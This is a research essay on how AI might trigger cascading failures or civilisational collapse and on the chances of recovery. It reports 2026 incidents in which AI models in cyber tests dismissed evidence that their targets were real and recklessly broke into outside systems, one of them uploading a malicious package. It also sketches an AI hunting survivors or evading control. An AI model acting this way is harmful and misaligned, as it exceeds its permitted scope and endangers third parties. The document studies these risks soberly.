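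Sienicki and Sienicki, who count irreversible collapse among three existential endpoints, also describe how a local failure could become a global catastrophe. The effects spread, later failures make earlier ones harder to fix, and people then lose the ability to organise a response. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence, because somebody may stop the process at any step.

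The initiating event may be a malfunction, deliberate misuse or an organisation's mistake. Where it occurs matters more than how large it is, because a small fault in a service that everything else relies on can do more harm than a large one in an isolated system.

A failure can become widespread in two ways. Many services may share a weakness and fail together, which engineers call *common-mode failure*, or one service may fail because it depends on another that has already failed. AI could contribute to common-mode failure if many services rely on the same model. Suppose two services each have a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same month with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about once in 800 years. If both services rely on the same AI model and fail exactly when it does, they fail together with probability 0.01, or about once in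 eight years. Each service still fails as often as before, so neither operator could detect the change from its own failure record.

The second way is a cascade. Electricity supports communications, which support logistics, which bring food and spare parts. A simple branching model shows when a cascade runs out. If each failed service brings down m others on average, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m), as long as m is below 1.

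If each failure causes an average of m further failures, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total when m is 0.5, and ten when m is 0.9. When m is 1 or more, the average total is no longer finite, and the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of services to disrupt or somebody intervenes. Real infrastructure is much less uniform than this. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 study by Buldyrev and colleagues, which found that linked networks can be more fragile together than any of them alone, but they warn that the result applies to specified models. Applying it to an actual country requires evidence about which services depend on which, and what backups they have.

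Feedback can raise m while the crisis is under way. If a power cut brings down the phone network, repair crews take longer to restore the power, so the phones stay down for longer. Losing coordination perhaps matters most. A society may still have all its engineers and equipment but be unable to send them where they are needed, because nobody knows which instructions are genuine or who has the authority to give them. Several backups don't help much if they all need the same network.

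To intervene, people have to notice the problem, understand it well enough to decide what to do, and act before the damage grows beyond what they can repair. If the number of failed services doubles every two hours and the first repair takes eight hours, sixteen times as many services will need repair by the time it is finished. Turning off the AI system that started the problem may not be enough, because its outputs may already have changed what other systems and people are doing. If a hospital or a payment network depends on the system, turning it off also causes damage. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems and practice at using them, since an operator with no alternative may be unwilling to turn the system off even if the off switch works.

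### Failure of critical infrastructure

A recent failure illustrates how such damage could happen, though AI did not cause it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries had trouble on the same day because they used the same product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, which took days.

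The other was a cascade that cut off electricity to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds on 28 April 2025. Trains stopped, and phones and card payments failed in many places. Grid operators had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning, with help from power lines to France and Morocco, where the grids were still running. In a worldwide failure, neighbouring grids might be down too.

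AI could make infrastructure safer by helping operators spot and respond to faults, but it could also introduce a shared weakness if operators in many countries hand control to similar systems. The European Commission's code for AI companies sets its shortest reporting deadline for this kind of harm. Companies that sign the code have two days to tell the authorities if one of their models may have led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with ten days for a death.

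Nobody has shown that any one AI model controls enough of the world's power, water or transport for a single fault to stop them together. Even a widespread outage might be short, because the world has many separate grids with varied equipment, and operators can run much of it manually. Some power stations can also start without outside electricity and then help to restart the others. The danger would be far greater if the event physically damaged equipment that takes a year or more to replace, because fuel and food stocks might run out before the repairs were finished. Anyone who claims that AI could collapse civilisation in this way has to explain how that would happen on several continents at once.

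### Cyberattacks and financial cascades

There is much better evidence for the early steps of a cyber cascade. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by experts from many countries and led by Bengio, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI. It left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

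Companies also test their models' cyber abilities, which OpenAI sorts into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier offers about as much as public sources do, or gives technical help with known methods of attack. A model reaches the highest tier if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The tiers describe what a model can do, but the amount of damage also depends on who uses the model, what it is connected to and how quickly defenders repair the flaws.

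An intruder in a company's network would also have to do much more to shut off a region's water. To cause a collapse, attackers would have to disrupt essential services in many countries and keep them down for months while thousands of engineers tried to restore them. No cyberattack has come close, with or without AI. Defenders can disconnect systems, restore them from backups and share what they learn, and they can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The main worry is that attacks could move faster than people can follow, with both sides handing their decisions to automated systems whose interactions nobody has tested.

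Financial markets already work at that speed. If many firms use similar AI systems, these may all sell at the same moment, pushing prices down and triggering more sales. In a similar crash on 6 May 2010, long before modern AI, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by several per cent in minutes. According to the regulators who investigated, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market interrupted the feedback long enough for buyers to return and prices to start recovering.

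In a financial crash, exchanges can suspend trading, and central banks can lend to banks that are short of cash. Farms and power stations also remain intact. A crash could still do terrible harm through unemployment and hunger, but it would lead to civilisational collapse only if payments or credit failed for so long that physical goods stopped moving. No AI-related incident has shown how that would happen despite government intervention.

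### A nuclear crisis influenced by AI

Nuclear war can do enormous damage with hardly any cascade, because a few orders are enough. The crucial step comes before those orders, when a leader decides how to respond to a warning. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2020 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on how military AI could add uncertainty, cause misperceptions and leave leaders less time to decide. An AI system might do this without controlling a weapon, for example by misreading sensor data or by giving confident but mistaken advice to two rival governments in the same week.

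The best evidence that false warnings are dangerous comes from the Cold War. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov had a few minutes to decide and his own reasons to doubt the system. An AI system that speeds up the process could remove that time, and officers could stop doubting a system that is usually right.

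In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published simulations in which leading language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In nearly all the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. These results can't show how likely a war is, because no real people die in a game and no general can refuse an order. They are still a good reason not to assume that a model's advice in a crisis will be cautious.

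No AI system is publicly known to have brought two states close to nuclear war. But the extent of AI use in nuclear command is largely secret, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for hospitals or banks. A crisis can end before a launch because readings from a second set of sensors differ from the first, or because leaders talk to each other and wait. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not cover the quality of the information on which humans decide.

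After a launch, stopping the damage would require persuading governments to stop firing. Deaths could pass every threshold in the table within days, and the longer-term outcome would depend on whether survivors could grow enough food. The state laws don't cover part of this pathway, because both California and New York exclude risks from lawful federal government activity.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

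AI's role in causing a pandemic may end before the first person is infected. The disease then spreads on its own, so this pathway doesn't depend on shared software or on any system staying switched on. The main uncertainty is how much AI adds to what a malicious person could already do.

Researchers call this addition *uplift*. To measure it, they have to compare people who use AI with similar people who use ordinary tools and sources. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a good result on an information task does not show that someone could succeed in a laboratory. A model belongs in OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical risk if, relative to the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat.

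Companies have acted on this risk without being sure that it exists. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons. These precautions were sensible, but they are weak evidence that AI makes such weapons easier to build, because failing to rule out a danger does not demonstrate it. No publicly known outbreak has begun with AI assistance. Anyone attempting to start one would also need materials, skill and facilities, would have to avoid being caught by suppliers or the police, and would have to produce a pathogen that spreads well and kills many of those it infects.

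If all of that happened, the branching model would apply directly. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays at 3, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth generation of spread. If isolation, masks and vaccines together prevent 70% of infections, R falls to 0.9 and each new case leads to an average of ten cases in total, including itself. So the public health response can be imperfect, but it has to cut transmission by more than two thirds before there are too many cases for it to handle.

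The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. This was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, yet electricity, food supplies and government continued almost everywhere. A much deadlier disease could disrupt them. If enough power station workers, lorry drivers and nurses are ill or afraid to go to work, the services needed to contain the disease begin to fail, and it spreads further. No recent pandemic has shown how many absences modern infrastructure can withstand.

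The pathways can also combine, which gives more reason to worry than any one of them alone. A pandemic is harder to contain if a cyberattack disables hospitals, and a flood of convincing fake announcements could stop people from following emergency instructions. Each problem might be manageable on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki describe such a compound failure as one possible pathway, but do not claim that it is more likely than a single overwhelming disaster. In the branching model, it would raise m in several places at once.

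### The break-ins during tests in 2026

In July, August and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

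These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can get into the systems of organisations unconnected to a test without anyone intending it, which is the first step in the chain. Two safeguards also failed for related reasons. The test environment was supposed to contain the models, and if it didn't, a model might have noticed that its targets were real and stopped. But the testers mistakenly believed that the environment was sealed, and they had told the models so. This weakened both safeguards, so the second was a less independent backup than it seemed. The package in the public repository could also have harmed people far from the test.

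The companies disclosed break-ins, but none of the later steps, in which failures spread from one sector to another or defeat attempts to repair them. The tasks were hacking exercises, so they provide little evidence of how often a model would attack anybody while doing ordinary work. Calculating a rate of incidents would also require the number of tests in which nothing went wrong.

It would be just as wrong to take comfort from the limited damage. Suppose ten such incidents took place, each with the same independent chance p of leading to a cascade. The probability that none did would be (1 − p)^10, which is 5% when p is about 0.26. Ten incidents without a cascade would therefore be compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a chance of a cascade as high as about one in four per incident. This calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, but later models will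 be more capable and may have access to more important systems.

Small incidents are most useful for finding out which safeguards fail, as near misses are in aviation, but only if companies report them. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. Both laws limit the term to incidents that cause death or injury, incidents in which a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, and incidents in which a model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls. A break-in that hurts nobody and involves no deception appears not to count. The EU code has a lower threshold and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models, even if nobody was hurt.

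## From collapse to extinction or recovery

If nobody stops a cascade in time and civilisation collapses worldwide, billions of people might die. Even so, the collapse would be existential only if the survivors died out or their descendants never rebuilt an advanced civilisation.

Humanity can recover from a collapse only if people survive it and then rebuild. If people have a 99% chance of surviving, and survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding, the chance of both is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. Extinction accounts for one percentage point of the remaining 11%, and failure to rebuild accounts for the rest. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) suggest treating extinction risk and existential risk as separate subjects. Collapse is a good reason to do so, because there is much better evidence about whether people would survive one than about whether they would rebuild.

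### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide an extinction event into its origin, its scaling and its endgame. The origin is how the damage begins, and prevention can stop it there. Scaling is how the damage becomes global despite people's efforts to contain it, as when an epidemic spreads or one power failure causes others. The endgame is how a global catastrophe reaches the last survivors, who include submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone with several years of stored food. The chance of extinction is a product:

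P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

If these probabilities are 20%, 10% and 1%, the chance of extinction is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. An event can be almost certain to pass two of the stages and still pose almost no threat to the species. Covid, for example, started and became global but was never going to kill everyone.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors sort endgames by how the last people die. A toxin might fill the whole atmosphere, or people might carry a slow-acting disease everywhere before anyone noticed it. An actor, such as an AI that pursues survivors, might deliberately try to kill everyone. In other endgames, people survive the catastrophe at first but can't last. It may ruin their habitat, for example by blocking out the sun for so many years that they can't grow food, or it may take away a capability they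 need in the long run.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put civilisational collapse in the last of these groups. In their example, a conventional war between the clients of rival powers escalates into a nuclear war. Some people survive, but civilisation never recovers, and perhaps thousands of years later a catastrophe that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided wipes humanity out. They call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open and important question.

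Two disasters in quick succession are a further danger, since the first may disable the defences against the second. A comparable case is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Flights had been diverted to the airport after a terrorist attack at another one, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Neither the attack nor an ordinary day's traffic would have caused the collision by itself.

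### Whether anyone would survive

Luisa Rodriguez's study on the EA Forum is the most detailed attempt to estimate humanity's chances of surviving a collapse. She asks whether a collapse lasting more than six months would lead to extinction within about a generation, and gives estimates for three cases, using a starting population of 8 billion.

| People killed at first | Survivors at first | Other damage | Survivors she expects after the worst is over | Chance of extinction, in her words |
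|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and a nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and a more severe nuclear winter, perhaps with biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

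Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died, perhaps in a pandemic. If it did collapse everywhere, the survivors would have what Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilisation from scratch, calls a grace period. Shops, warehouses and grain stores would still hold food, and cars would still run. These supplies would last 4 billion people between several months and a year. Rodriguez expects people to fight over them, and a great many to starve, until the remaining supplies could support those left for one to ten years. They would have to learn to feed themselves in that time.

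History gives some reason to doubt that they could. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes well-equipped European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. But Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow food where they live. Everyone else would have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and books. In a popular survival handbook, Rodriguez found almost all the information that the explorers had lacked. Many people would still fail, because a handbook is a poor substitute for years of practice, but humanity would die out only if nearly everyone failed.

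Readers of the post disagreed about whether a collapse would happen in this case. One argued that a collapse would make no sense after a pandemic that left infrastructure intact, because half as many people would need half as much food and could farm the better half of the land with the better half of the machinery. Another replied that workers in essential industries might stay at home out of fear. He had looked into whether soldiers could replace them, and it did not seem feasible. Neither argued that a collapse would end in extinction.

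If a nuclear war killed 90% of people, the survivors' main problem would be growing food. In the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by only 5 to 10°C. Farming might still be possible in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. She expects the cooling to last no more than ten years, after which ordinary farming could resume. Fallout would kill many more people, but by her rough calculation current arsenals would make at most 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal.

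This case is harsher than most published forecasts of nuclear war. In a 2022 model, a war between the United States and Russia kills more than 5 billion people and leaves about 3 billion alive. Another research team predicts much less soot and milder effects. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites both and concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. David Denkenberger, who directs a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, was more cautious in his comments on Rodriguez's post. Some crops could grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but farmers mostly plant them far away, and the seeds might not arrive in time if long-distance cooperation ended. He doesn't expect extinction, but thinks its probability is not negligible.

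If 99.99% of people died, the 800,000 survivors would at first have more food than they could eat before it spoiled. The danger is that they might be too scattered to repopulate. Rodriguez estimates that the *minimum viable population*, the smallest number of survivors from which the species could repopulate, is between 100 and 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. One thousand people is about one in eight million of those now alive.

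Groups smaller than this would have to find one another. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the Earth's land in groups of ten, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. For groups of 100, the area would be about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez thinks it extremely likely that some would meet within a generation, because people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and could light beacons or repair radios. She doesn't account for mountains and oceans in these estimates, and she worries that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection.

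A population that falls below the minimum can still recover. Rodriguez points out that the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several genetic diseases. Those 350 people lived in a farming society with towns and trade, so the example is evidence about the effects of inbreeding but not about surviving a collapse.

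Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, when a bad harvest or an epidemic could kill the few remaining groups. This range is a judgement, and she is open about how little work some of her judgements rest on. She reports spending five to ten hours on how people would survive without food, water and power in the mildest case, and about an hour on whether scattered groups would find each other. Her conclusion for the milder cases is more robust than these hours suggest, because the gap between hundreds of millions of people and 1,000 is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if she were wrong about a great deal.

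### Many separate groups and one common shock

To show how wrong she would have to be, Rodriguez calculates the chance that every group of survivors dies out. If there are n groups and each independently has a probability q of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is q^n. With 8 million survivors and q at 99%, that chance depends heavily on how many groups they form.

| Groups | People in each group | Chance of extinction if the groups are independent | Chance of extinction with a 5% common shock |
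|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10,000 | About 0.03%, or 1 in 3,000 | About 5% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% | 48% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% | 93% |

The 92% figure assumes that a group of a million people has a 99% chance of dying out completely. Rodriguez finds this implausible, and it is much less believable for a million people than for 10,000. Extinction is harder to rule out when fewer people survive. If there are 800,000 survivors in eight groups of 100,000, and q is 80%, which she considers the highest reasonable figure for groups of that size, the chance of extinction is about 17%.

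The assumption that matters most is independence. Rodriguez defends it on the grounds that a drought or a contaminated river affects one region and not the others, and that groups with little transport would rarely infect or attack distant ones. She also warns that the calculation gives too low an answer if their fates are linked. The last column of the table shows how much too low. It adds a common shock, with a probability c, that kills every group at once:

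P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × q^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of groups grows, but the first doesn't change, so the chance of extinction can never be lower than c. With 800 groups, a common shock with a probability of 5% makes extinction more than 150 times as likely as it would be if the groups' fates were independent. If each group's own chance of dying out is 50% instead of 99%, the chance of extinction is still 5%. Dividing survivors into more groups therefore protects them only against local misfortunes.

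The crucial number is therefore c, which can't be estimated from the arithmetic about groups. A nuclear winter that lasted far longer than ten years could kill every group, as could a disease that people had already carried everywhere. A single disaster could also kill all the survivors if they had fled to one habitable region. Some shocks don't kill every group but raise q for all of them, which has a similar effect when there are only a few groups.

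*No Place to Hide?* (2026) reviews how well different places would withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks, volcanic eruptions and several other threats, and finds none that is resilient against all of them. Australia does best, but it would still need continued trade. A combination of disasters could leave fewer refuges than any one of them would. Resilience here means that a society keeps working, which is a much higher standard than a thousand people staying alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh also considers combined threats, and still calls total extinction "a very high bar".

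The reassuring estimates also assume weapons roughly like today's. One of Rodriguez's readers, who thought her too pessimistic about the two milder cases, expected most of the extinction risk from war to come from future arsenals. He imagined a war with millions of nuclear weapons, a large variety of biological weapons and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, including those in bunkers. Weapons like these would kill groups that a natural disaster would miss, so c would be much higher.

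### What past collapses can show

Humanity has survived the collapse of many societies, but this is limited evidence that it would survive a worldwide collapse. Sabin Roman, in *Theories and Models*, quotes Joseph Tainter's influential definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. The fall of the western Roman Empire fits this definition well, even though Constantinople stood and China was unaffected. No past collapse was a worldwide failure of food, water and power, so none of them shows what people do when there is no functioning society anywhere to help them, trade with them or conquer them.

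Epidemics in the Americas come closest in the share of people killed. By one estimate, diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous population in the century or so after 1492, the same proportion as in Rodriguez's nuclear case. The peoples of the Americas survived, which supports her view that even enormous losses leave enough people to continue. But the case is poor evidence about recovery, because Europeans conquered the largest states during the epidemics and the technology that later spread across the continents came largely from overseas.

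Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on the history of more than 400 societies over about 5,000 years. Kemp, who also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, calls a state or empire built on domination a "Goliath", and argues that inequality and the extraction of wealth make such societies fragile. Many ordinary people did rather well after a Goliath fell, because they no longer had to pay its taxes or fight its wars. Kemp cites evidence that people became taller and healthier after the fall of Rome.

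He expects a modern collapse to be harsher. When ancient states fell, most of their people knew how to farm or herd and could go on doing so. Today far more people depend on industrial systems, states have nuclear weapons, and the climate is changing faster than it did in most earlier crises. These are good reasons to expect a modern collapse to kill a much larger share of the population, but weaker reasons to expect extinction. According to a figure Rodriguez cites, about 27% of the world's people, or more than 2 billion, still earn their living from agriculture.

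People have also lost skills and not regained them for a very long time. The Torres Islanders of Vanuatu stopped being able to build seaworthy canoes. Europeans largely lost the ability to build in concrete for well over a thousand years, although Roman buildings made of it were still standing. Henrich explains that most pupils are a little worse than their teacher and only a large group is likely to include a few who are better, so in a small population the skill declines with each generation. Survivors today would have books, which the Torres Islanders did not, but surgeons and engineers learn much of what they know by working alongside someone experienced.

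### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez also wrote a draft about recovery, which starts with survivors who have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. Farming should return quickly if the climate allows it. After the climate became warmer and more stable about 11,700 years ago, people invented farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years.

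The recovery of industry is harder to judge because an industrial revolution has happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising centuries earlier, and that another society would probably have done so if Britain hadn't. Others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, suitable institutions and a culture of invention. We can't tell from one case how much luck was involved, so Rodriguez uses two assumptions. In her central case, an agricultural society takes 10,000 years on average to industrialise. In her pessimistic case, only 10% of societies like ours would have industrialised as early as we did, and the average is 90,000 years.

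Survivors would not start from nothing, so she then estimates how much faster or slower each of several conditions would make them:

- Leftover machines and materials, set against scarcer natural resources, multiply the speed of recovery by 0.5 to 1.5.
- Surviving knowledge multiplies it by 1.1 to 2.
- Faster population growth multiplies it by 1.1 to 3.
- Inherited institutions and values, such as scientific method, multiply it by 5 to 10.
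- Hostility to technology multiplies it by 0.9 to 1.

The low figures multiply to about 2.7 and the high ones to 90. Dividing 10,000 years by these numbers gives a recovery time of about 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000, so her full range is 100 to 33,000 years.

Most of the estimated speed of recovery comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls that part of the estimate very speculative. Without it, the combined multiplier would range from about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could take twice as long as the original industrialisation. A culture of science might well outlast a collapse in some places, as religions have outlasted empires, but it would have to last for generations among people mainly concerned with growing enough food.

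In the last step, Rodriguez converts time into a probability of extinction. She assumes that the survivors' descendants will eventually industrialise unless something natural, such as a supervolcano, kills them first. For the natural risk, she uses a result from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). If the annual rate of extinction is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Our genus, *Homo*, has lasted about 2 million years. A rate of 1 in 870,000 a year would have given it only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true natural rate is probably lower.

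At this rate, the chance of lasting long enough to recover is:

- for 100 years, e^(−100/870,000) ≈ 99.99%
- for 33,000 years, e^(−33,000/870,000) ≈ 96.3%, which Rodriguez gives as 97%.

Her estimate of a 97 to 99.99% chance of recovery comes from this formula. Even 33,000 years is short compared with 870,000, so almost any plausible recovery time would have produced a high estimate. The formula measures the chance of surviving natural hazards during the wait, and assumes that nothing can prevent recovery permanently. If there were a 10% chance of a permanent obstacle, such as the loss of an essential resource that could never be replaced, the chance of recovery could not exceed 90%, however short the recovery time was otherwise.

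The figure of 1 in 870,000 may be biased, because people can only study their past if their ancestors survived it, which might make a dangerous world look safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, correcting for the bias raises their bounds by less than a factor of two. The bounds fail only if intelligence always takes a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which they find implausible. They also deliberately left out dangers that humans create, which is a more serious limitation. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that the rate doesn't account for how natural threats would interact with the fragility of modern civilisation.

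### Why Rodriguez became more pessimistic

Rodriguez stopped working on the draft more than two years before publishing it, and released it because other researchers were already relying on it. She labelled it outdated, warned that parts were likely to be substantially wrong, and wrote that she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. She no longer holds the estimate of 97 to 99.99%, but she did not give a new one.

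Her biggest reason for changing her mind was climate change. Emissions might make the world so hot that farming would be much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If recovery had to wait 300,000 years for a suitable climate, the same formula would give the survivors only a 71% chance of lasting that long, and by then they might have lost every advantage they inherited. This danger would exist even if the collapse had nothing to do with the climate, because the carbon dioxide would already be in the air.

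The other common objection to recovery is that fuel would be scarce. Britain industrialised on coal that lay near the surface, and people have since extracted much of the coal, oil and gas that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez did not think this would prevent a first recovery. In 2018 a single surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal, roughly twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also burn charcoal and use wind and water power, and they would find huge amounts of refined metal in abandoned cities. But an American's way of life takes about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, which Dartnell calculates would require 14 horses and more than 100 people working day and night. Fuel scarcity seems more likely to delay the return of industry than to prevent it, at least after a first collapse.

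ÓhÉigeartaigh lists Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" among the few works that explore what might lead to extinction or recovery after a collapse. It appeared in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), edited by Miguel Centeno and colleagues. Rodriguez says her draft draws heavily on research by Dartnell and Belfield and on conversations with them, so any agreement between her work and theirs is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

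### More than one collapse

A civilisation that recovers can collapse again. If each recovery had a 97% chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.97^10, or about 74%. Each recovery would probably be harder than the last, because earlier ones would use up resources. The first society to rebuild might find coal in Wyoming, for example, but burning it would leave less for the next. Rodriguez thought there might be enough resources to recover once or a few times, but was much less sure there would be enough for many recoveries.

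In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, an EA Forum writer who posts as Arepo has tried to model such sequences as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. The states include preindustrial civilisation, industrial civilisation and a "time of perils", in which people can build weapons capable of destroying their civilisation but have no self-sufficient settlements elsewhere. The chain ends in extinction or in the settlement of other star systems, which the model treats as lasting safety.

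In a simplified model, a civilisation that fully recovers from collapse may still never reach safety. Suppose that a civilisation in its time of perils has a 50% chance of reaching safety, a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of collapsing and then rebuilding. If the odds are the same in every round, the chance P of eventually reaching safety satisfies P = 0.5 + 0.4P, so P is about 83%. A civilisation that has rebuilt after a collapse has the same 83% chance as the one before it.

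Now suppose that later civilisations have fewer resources, and that their chances are 20% for safety, 20% for extinction and 60% for another collapse. Their chance of ever reaching safety is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 50%. The present civilisation's chance is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70%. A collapse would cut humanity's chance of reaching safety from 70% to 50%, even though people in this example always rebuild. If all the value of the future depends on reaching safety, the collapse destroys about 29% of it. That is an enormous loss, but too small to be existential at either value of α that Greaves suggests.

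These numbers are only illustrations. Arepo guessed that some plausible assumptions would make a collapse almost as bad as extinction, but the post gives no estimates to establish this. Its reasoning is still useful because it implies that, if civilisation can recover only a few times, a war that burns cities and wastes metals is worse than a pandemic that kills as many people but leaves everything else intact. Saving resources for several future civilisations might also matter more than helping the next one recover quickly.

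Damage far short of a collapse also reduces humanity's long-term chances in this kind of model. Arepo gives the example of a depression that sets the world back ten years. If the risk of a major collapse is 0.2% a year, ten more years in the time of perils add about 2 percentage points to the total risk. If a collapse reduces humanity's long-term chances by a fifth, the depression reduces them by about 0.4%.

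*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023), a later version of the model, removes the stage in which survivors struggle to stay alive, because Arepo had accepted Rodriguez's conclusion that they would almost certainly get through it. It also treats today's time of perils separately from all later ones. Later civilisations would have little or no fossil fuel, and would have to get through their own equivalents of the Cuban missile crisis. But they would also have at least one earlier disaster to learn from, so it isn't obvious that their chances would be worse in every respect.

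Survivors might also inherit weapons. Rodriguez thinks that people who can barely feed themselves would be unable to use nuclear or biological weapons. One reader objected that some groups could regain this ability long before anyone had restored treaties, a chain of command or a balance of power. These groups might also want revenge if the first catastrophe was an attack. On this argument, a partial collapse that left arsenals working could be more dangerous in the long run than a complete one. Arepo allows for this by letting civilisation go straight from its present state to a later time of perils in which it has lost much of its technology but still has its warheads.

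The models treat AI only roughly, and they leave out whether people would hold better or worse values after a collapse. They also count a society that lives well but never settles another star system as a failure, a judgement that Cremer and Kemp would reject. But the idea of repeated perils applies directly to a collapse caused by AI, because a society that recovered completely could build advanced AI again. How it did so would depend partly on whether anyone still knew what had happened the first time.

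## Whether AI could kill everyone, and whether AI in control would

Most of the evidence that people would survive a collapse assumes that scattered groups of survivors have largely independent fates and that nothing is hunting them. An asteroid could hit all of the groups at once and a pathogen can mutate, but neither can search for the people it missed. An AI system that set out to kill people could look for survivors, learn what had protected them and try something else. Even groups living far apart would then no longer have independent fates, because the same adversary would be pursuing all of them.

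Suppose 800 groups survive a first disaster, and each later attack eliminates half of those left. Ten such attacks would leave less than one group on average. Natural disasters rarely repeat like this. A supervolcano, for example, does not usually erupt again before people have recovered. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, similarly argues that something that aims for the wrong outcomes is much more dangerous than something that does damage by accident.

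To attack again, however, the AI would have to survive the first disaster too. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently provide. A catastrophe severe enough to threaten human survival would also shut down the power stations and chip factories that keep AI running. The comparison with a persistent hunter therefore fits only an AI whose machines can run an economy without human workers. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as Axios summarised it in September, the systems it assessed could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

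### Whether AI could do it

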